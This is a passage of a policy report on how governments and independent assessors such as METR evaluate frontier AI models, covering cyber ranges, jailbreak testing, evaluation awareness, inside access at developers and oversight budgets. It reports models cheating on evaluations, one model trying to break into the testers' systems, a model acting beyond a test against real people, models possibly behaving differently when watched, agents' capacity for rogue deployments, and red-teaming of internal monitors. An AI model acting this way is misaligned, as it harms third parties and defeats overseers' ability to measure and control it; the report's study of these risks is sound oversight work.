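A government that runs its own tests on a model doesn't have to rely on the developer's claims about what the model can do. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

### How governments test models, and on what terms

By December 2025 the UK institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It often gets only a short time with a model before release, which is one reason it chose automated tests early on, according to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. In 2023 evaluators mostly asked models questions and graded the answers. The institute moved on to puzzles in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a computer system, and then to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to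 attack.

To find out what a model can do, testers ask the developer to turn off its safeguards, because a refusal would hide the ability. They test the safeguards by leaving them on and trying to get past them.

CAISI has also tested finished products. In July 2025 it examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. The testers first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the agent's computer for that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. This account comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), but a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. CAISI's testers evidently had the skill to find serious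 problems, even though developers' documents for some later models don't credit them with finding any.

The presidential order of June 2026 created a second American channel, for cyber capabilities only. The White House assigned its design to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, in consultation with NIST's director. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects that the new assessments may build on CAISI's work. A developer can ask whether a model still under development meets the classified threshold. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), considers the arrangement voluntary in form but substantial in practice, because it sets up government benchmarks and a review period before release.

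The review period depends on when the developer plans to share the model, so the company could use it in-house for months before officials saw it. CBS News reported in September that neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results of the reviews or even say who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it.

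### Breaking into a simulated company

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute, AISI, published the results of its hardest network test so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger defences, and its designers had not deliberately included a way in.

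Each model started with no login details on a computer connected to the network. It had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. The testers gave it no guidance beyond this objective. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the typical times and costs, and *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) gives the number of runs.

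| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short one more run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so we can be 95 percent confident that it would succeed at least 78 percent of the time on this network under these conditions.

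Several test conditions favoured the attacker. The models' safeguards were off. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. The testers had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. A router setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but weaker evidence that they can break in. The institute plans to test separately how models perform when they start outside the network and when they start inside it.

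A larger computing budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results, and the institute described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The British government learned this without relying on OpenAI's account of its models. Its own staff built the network and ran the attacks, and they could confirm that an attack had succeeded by checking one password record. But they depended on OpenAI to supply versions without safeguards, and they couldn't learn from the test whether the company had a stronger model that it hadn't shared.

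The result contradicted the institute's own prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Even officials who test frontier models for a living misjudged the pace of progress, which is a good reason for a regulator to measure capabilities rather than ask experts to estimate them.

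The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the finding at once, advising organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, urged them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. But Haigh also warned, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the test didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team.

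### What officials learn by giving every developer the same test

The institute has so far run Zero Energy only on OpenAI's models, so comparing developers still requires its older tests. One set has 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent, Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 52.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 48.6, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Because the two companies' best scores are less than three points apart, an official would know that holding back one company's model would do little to prevent the capability from being used. Neither developer could establish this from its own tests, because it can't normally test a rival's model with the safeguards off.

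Small differences in these scores mean little. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts in one set of results and three of ten in another. The institute has found that models do better when testers let them use more computing power, so a fair comparison requires giving each model the same amount.

Repeating its tests also lets the institute estimate how fast the whole field is advancing. In May it reported that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. No model had completed one simulated attack on industrial controls until a later round of tests, when a model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The institute cautions in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* that the trend can't show when AI will reach a particular level or how it would perform against defended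 company systems. Zero Energy has since answered part of the question about defended systems.

AISI has also compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July it found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap gives officials a rough idea of how long a developer's safeguards can keep a new capability from criminals, who can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. This estimate may not hold for the latest jumps in ability, since AISI warned that it doesn't predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Officials can measure the gap without any company's consent.

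In December 2025 the UK government reported that the institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that the strength of those safeguards also varied between companies. The time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting past a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. A developer knows how long its own safeguards lasted, but finding out which company's are weaker requires attacking models from several companies.

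Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. The institute's most recent finding on trends, published in December 2026 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), is that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. It had warned of this in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.), a report based partly on 25 interviews with experts.

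### What the tests miss

Government testers see only the models that companies show them. A test timed to a release might never cover a model like the OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

A company can also restrict how officials test a model it shares. OpenAI temporarily asked the UK institute to use only OpenAI's own models to process the tested model's full written reasoning. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). A regulator with legal powers could refuse such a condition, but a tester that relies on the company's permission may have to accept it or lose access.

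Scores can be too high because models cheat, for instance by finding the answers in the test software. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and it describes its counts as minimums because its detection software may have missed some cases. When testers accidentally made one task impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems. It did no damage, but testers who recorded only a pass or fail would have missed the attempt.

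In a later case, the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute disclosed the incident and no longer runs its cyber tests this way. A sealed test would probably not have shown this behaviour, but officials shouldn't have put outsiders at risk to learn about it. Developers' records of ordinary use would be a safer source of such evidence.

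Regulators also learn little about a company from testing its model. The tests can't show who inside the company may use the model, whether managers overruled a worried engineer, or how staff respond to a warning. The UK institute has gone a little further by testing attacks against the monitoring software that some frontier companies use internally. But this doesn't show whether staff read the software's alerts, and even software that catches every attack is useless if they don't.

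### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness makes it harder to predict a model's behaviour from a test. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which reported the institute's December findings. The figure doesn't measure how often the model behaved differently as a result, and a model may suspect a test without changing its behaviour.

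If a model suspects it is being tested, the effect on the results depends on how that suspicion changes its behaviour. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 percent of tasks when it thinks it is being tested and in 5 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80 percent of test runs and 20 percent of real tasks, it will break the rule in 1.8 percent of test runs and 4.2 percent of real tasks. If the 1 and 5 percent rates are swapped, perhaps because the model thinks nothing real is at stake in a test, the test will overstate the danger. A regulator that knows only how often the model suspects a test can't tell whether to adjust the measured rate up or down.

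cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test seemed to influence a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But it published little about whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made.

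OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports some evidence against the common fear that models behave better in tests than in real use. OpenAI's models suspected a test far more often in one evaluation than in real coding work. Yet the models that thought most about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. If that holds generally, a regulator could use such tests to rank models even when it can't trust the exact rates. But a rule that forbids release above a certain rate of misconduct needs the exact rate. The evidence comes from one company's study of its own models and covers one kind of behaviour, so it doesn't show that a ranking across several companies would be reliable.

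### Whether more capable models outrun their overseers

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure and testing become less effective as AI systems become more capable than the people who oversee them. The paper rates six ways of governing AI, from American courts' use of sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, does no better than untrained volunteers. Courts can't examine it, but only because its maker treats the method as a trade secret, so forcing disclosure would mostly solve the problem. A frontier model, however, may recognise that it is being evaluated and change its behaviour. Rost argues that even full access to the model's weights and training records would not then be enough, because oversight depends on people being able to judge the system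 for themselves.

The institute's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor supports this argument, but the Zero Energy test counts against the broadest version of it. The models did original security research that the institute had not seen from any earlier model, but its staff knew for certain whether each attack had worked. Checking a result can be much easier than producing it, but this helps only when a task has a result that people can check. People can check whether an attacker controls a network, but no single record would prove that a model had worked on a company's code for a month without hiding a flaw in it.

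Evaluation awareness also weakens some findings much more than others. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it has that ability whether or not it believed it was being tested. If it fails, it may lack the ability or it may have held back, and testers will find it harder to tell which as models improve. Good behaviour in a test is the weakest evidence, since it could come from good training or from caution about being watched. Regulators can therefore rely on tests to reveal dangers for longer than they can rely on them to show that a model is safe.

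Disclosure can still help at the frontier. Leading developers hide much of what governments don't know about them, such as how much computing power they used or which unreleased models they run, for ordinary commercial reasons. The COMPAS method is hidden for the same kind of reason. Rost concedes that a highly capable system would count against the pattern if disclosure could reveal its secrets. The frontier companies have many such secrets, but also models that even full disclosure might not explain.

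Rost presents the pattern as a hypothesis, since one person made all the ratings and there were only six cases. The two cases with the largest gap in ability, the UK institute and the voluntary commitments, also depend on companies' consent, so weak legal powers could explain their poor ratings just as well as clever models could. The EU AI Office, which can now compel access to frontier models, may help separate the two explanations. If it still can't judge the models even with that access, Rost's argument will look much stronger.

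### Governments or private testers

The best argument for government testing is that governments can use secret information. An intelligence agency knows things about hostile hackers that it won't share with a private laboratory, and developers would find it harder to train their models to pass a classified benchmark. Government testers also don't depend on developers for their income, so they lack the incentive that made Gujarat's auditors lenient. And they can pass results straight to the agencies that need them, as the UK institute did with Zero Energy.

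But a government has interests of its own. The Trump administration wants American companies to win a race with China, which gives it a reason to play down bad results. The NSA decides which models the June order covers. It also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might prefer to keep secret some of the software flaws that models find. Outsiders can't judge whether either interest has affected the American reviews, because the framework and the results are secret.

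Private testers can publish more, although the companies may limit what they say. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave it the model's unedited written reasoning and answers to some questions about risk. METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, so the model's score depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. This finding was useful and unfavorable to OpenAI, but METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't know what it would have contained without that requirement.

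Governments and private companies can share the testing, as they did when a private security company helped the UK institute build Zero Energy. Governments could keep the tests that need intelligence about attackers or dangerous biological knowledge, and pay private laboratories to run the rest on models and terms that the developer doesn't choose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting important AI outputs purely on "institutional faith". The same standard should apply to public and private testers. Each could let a second team, with security clearance if the test is secret, repeat a sample of its runs.

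## What assessors learned from access inside AI companies

Testing a model reveals little about the company that built it, including how its staff use AI and whether their research is speeding up. In 2026, several frontier developers let outsiders study these questions inside their companies. METR, the nonprofit that caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests, published several of these studies. It worked only by invitation and on terms agreed with the companies.

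### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined whether AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic. If it was, dangerous abilities might appear before anyone had prepared for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop it.

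The METR team that assessed Anthropic was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to extracts from METR's report on thezvi's blog, Anthropic gave the team test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and counts of code written. The team also held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring acceleration met the team often and did some of the data collection and analysis. But the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

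METR concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, such as coding problems with a right answer, and METR was less sure about messier work.

Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that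 Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

One big jump can also make a run of scores look steeper. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one), Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection. Anthropic's Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and Ord calculated that without the one-off gain such runs usually bring, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Suppose the index used to rise 15 points a year, then the underlying pace increased to 21 and a single large model added 8 more. The index would rise 29 points that year, nearly double the old rate, but only 21 the next.

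The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR didn't rely mainly on the index, and that the index was just the part of its analysis that Anthropic had let it publish. He may be right, but readers can't check.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would still have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

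Drawing on public scores, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models made the same shift in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, so nostalgebraist questions whether Anthropic's needs a different explanation. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration, one might also expect progress in the industry's best models to have sped up twice, but it did not.

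METR allows for this in its list of limitations, where it says its estimate could be too high if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. The two accounts partly agree about late 2025 and differ mainly about what was driving progress a year later. A study of one company can't settle that. If AI assistance was the cause, progress in OpenAI's models should also have sped up a second time as its coding agents improved, and an assessor would need OpenAI's internal records to check.

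Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But the figures came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR found such reports hard to interpret.

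METR's own research gave it reason for caution. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents typically said AI tools tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The gap may arise because people save time on tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

AI could speed up some tasks 12-fold without making the whole company 12 times as fast. If AI sped up a share *s* of the work 12 times and left the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up would be 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/12), which equals 2 when *s* is about 0.55. Staff who wrote code 12 times as fast but waited just as long for experiments to finish could therefore honestly report a 12-fold gain, but assessors would learn little from that answer about the company's overall pace.

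### What access added

METR's team had not expected AI progress to have sped up much, because they assumed that improvements get harder to find and that progress depends on growing computing power. A marked acceleration would therefore require a very large increase in some other input. After seeing the internal evidence, most people on the project thought the pace had about doubled, although they still disagreed among themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from AI, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and said afterwards that he had been seriously wrong.

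Some of this was visible from outside the companies. Anthropic had published a figure showing that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In July, METR's Kwa (2026) used this figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could achieve. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. In the document accompanying its Haiku model, Anthropic had also estimated that its index scores were rising about 1.7 times as fast as before.

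Adding newer unreleased models raised that estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9, which is small relative to a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The internal scores may have mattered more for the shape of the trend. thezvi argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace, and that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart several ways and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted quite well. Both accounts conclude that progress has sped up, but by different amounts.

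In tests of public models, METR also found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But such tests can't show why progress is fast. To explain that, METR needed Anthropic's records of computing power, staffing and research methods. Outsiders would have struggled even to rule out computing power as the cause, because their estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high.

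Access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. The company had set a threshold at the point where AI doubled the pace of its research progress. By then, it planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

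*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the company had exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

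In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market flotation that it has crossed the threshold and is evaluating the implications.

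A law against false statements would probably not have applied to the public statement, since 1.97 is less than 2. An official who read only the public report would have thought the company was still below its threshold. The threshold was also badly suited to the evidence. Nobody can tell 1.97 from 2.03 when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, so a company that waits until it is sure it has passed 2 could take its precautions many months late.

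### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages. It could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

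Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said they were made because the information was commercially sensitive and because publishing it might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

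The second reason is serious. If a new training method explained part of the acceleration, describing it would help every rival. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which passages Anthropic removed for safety and which for profit. They also can't test the estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, or compare it with nostalgebraist's explanation, because the records that would help are confidential. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

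METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would therefore not have settled the matter. METR found no bottleneck likely to halt progress within 12 months, but its view of particular bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it had little confidence in its final assessment. It was also unsure how well the index reflected real abilities. According to Rodriguez, METR noted that scores in mathematics had not risen much faster than before, even though AI had begun to help solve famous open problems.

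Anthropic therefore lacked some of the knowledge that METR had come to find, and no amount of access could have supplied it.

### When the company's evidence is weak

METR (2026) had already found that a developer's private evidence can be poor. In May 2026, it published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic argued in the report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR judged that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

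Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought that the survey had too few respondents, that its answer options were too coarse, and that its wording might have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. Six months later, METR concluded that roughly this was happening.

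METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. Anthropic was expected to change the public version of the report in response, and METR published an updated review alongside the original.

METR found the faults in Anthropic's assessment by examining how the evidence supported the conclusion. An official who checked only whether the assessment had been filed, or whether its conclusion was right, would have found nothing wrong. Assessors therefore need more than access to a company's files. They also need to be able to request experiments, because one well-designed experiment may be worth more than a hundred interviews with staff who overestimate how much AI helps them.

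Inside access produces firmer results when assessors can check their findings directly. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. A METR employee did this at Anthropic and published the results in March. In October, METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The company can repeat an attack to confirm that it gets past the monitor, so nobody has to trust the attacker's judgement. An estimate of what caused a year of research progress is much harder to check.

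### Four developers at once

The assessment at Anthropic produced local knowledge. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a longer-term plan to build system-level knowledge by assessing each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and combining the results into regular public assessments of the industry.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was the first attempt at such an assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' full written reasoning. The companies also gave METR confidential information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which confidential facts could be made public, and then wrote one report on all four.

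In the report, METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might try them) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means for one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop in the following months.

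No single company could have reached a conclusion about all four developers. Someone who knew only one developer's weaknesses would probably blame its engineers. If all four have similar weaknesses, the cause is more likely to be a lack of good methods, and the remedy is research rather than a penalty.

METR's report left out much of what a regulator would most want from a comparison of the companies. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between their capabilities or safety. It also withheld some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. It said it made such choices because it needed good working relationships with the companies. METR's staff had inside access to all four developers and may well have known whose monitoring was weakest, but readers can't tell from the report.

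Each company could also withdraw, without METR telling anyone, until it approved the confidential information for publication. This removes an important pressure to disclose, because outsiders can't tell whether an absent developer withdrew after an embarrassing finding or was never invited.

METR's access terms varied between studies. One of the lightest arrangements was for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report.

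| Study | What METR saw | The company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Best internal models and confidential information from four companies | Could redact its own information or withdraw, but could not block the report | Some supporting details, which METR did not always point out |
| Review on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact or veto the review | Nothing |
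| Assessment of acceleration, August to October | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic could have blocked publication of the study with the least access, but it removed nothing from it. It removed a great deal from the study with the most access. Three studies are too few to establish a pattern, but a company has an obvious reason to want more control over what is published when it shows an assessor more. Assessors with deeper access may therefore learn more without being able to tell the public much more.

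### From invitation to legal duty

In September 2026, during METR's study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Anthropic's own commitment included embedding outside evaluators in the company. McCandlish said METR's study was separate from this commitment and began well before it, but showed why such evaluators were a good idea. Jurkovic and colleagues noted that Anthropic's announcement described more access than they had been given, and expected different terms in future.

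A company that makes such a commitment can still decide whom to invite, what to show them and when they leave. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, went further and proposed a law that would put evaluators inside frontier developers and let government block risky training. The law would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's study took 78 days, so an assessment of that depth would only just fit within a 90-day wait, if the evaluators already knew the company.

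According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, a discussion draft in Congress called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, if Anthropic kept up the pace METR estimated, it would make progress that would have taken about three years at its earlier rate.

A legal right of access would change several of the terms METR had to accept. A developer couldn't withdraw after a bad finding. Evaluators could insist on seeing the information that Anthropic considered too sensitive to give METR, and could ask every developer for the same measurements, defined in the same way. They would also have less reason to avoid comparing developers, because their access wouldn't depend on the goodwill of a company that compared poorly.

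Anthropic's main argument for redaction would also be much weaker. Its concern was that rivals would read the report, but a regulator can read the full version in confidence. thezvi suggests that Congress obtain METR's complete report now by issuing a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents. The public would still see only the redacted version, but officials who had read the full report could say whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusions and whether each redaction was justified.

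Holding so many secrets would make the evaluators a target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An agency with the internal research records of every frontier developer would attract more capable attackers, and a leak could do what Anthropic said it feared. Evaluators can reduce this danger by examining the most sensitive records on the company's own systems and taking away only their conclusions.

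Legal power would matter most after the evaluators had finished. METR could report that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold, but it couldn't make the company act. A regulator could require the stronger security and monitoring that Anthropic had said it would have in place by the time it crossed the threshold, or forbid the company to use a new model for research until those measures were ready.

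Legal compulsion might also reduce the voluntary help that evaluators receive. METR said Anthropic had shared much more than it expected, and the two researchers who knew the subject best gave it a lot of their time. A law can't make engineers volunteer doubts that evaluators didn't think to ask about, and a company that expects a penalty may route every question through its lawyers. Bank supervisors have legal powers and still talk with banks often and informally, but they usually raise problems in confidence and give the bank time to fix them. AI evaluators could do the same with most weaknesses, and reserve formal orders for developers that hide information or leave a serious danger in place.

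## Staffing, money and independence of those who oversee AI

A law that gave evaluators access to every frontier developer would also have to provide staff and funding for the evaluations. The bodies that now oversee frontier AI differ greatly in how much they have of each.

### Staff, budgets and computing power

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, but other researchers use them too, so that figure isn't comparable with a yearly budget. The British government pledged £240 million for the institute in its 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October.

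CAISI has far less. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research in fiscal year 2026 but reserved only $10 million of it for CAISI, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work, so CAISI presumably has fewer. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million in 2027. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill to make the center permanent would provide $20 million a year, but that its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need close to $100 million.

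The EU AI Office employs more than 140 people, but most of them don't oversee frontier models. Its AI safety unit has just over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that this unit and the compliance unit together had 71 staff in August 2026 and expected about 40 more posts in 2027. That would bring their total to about 111. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

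California and New York have placed oversight of frontier AI in existing departments. To read developers' reports, each state needs someone who can tell when a summary leaves out an important assumption, but neither needs a testing laboratory.

### What a comparison with developers proves

California classifies a frontier developer as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. CAISI's whole budget is 2 percent of that amount. When HM Treasury announced a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, about three times AISI's yearly funding. No overseer could match that offer, although the credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value.

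With these ratios, a developer can outspend its overseer on almost any question it cares about. The overseer may still be doing its job, because checking selected claims takes fewer people than building the product. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST. That count doesn't prove its oversight is working, since an evaluation might take an afternoon or several months.

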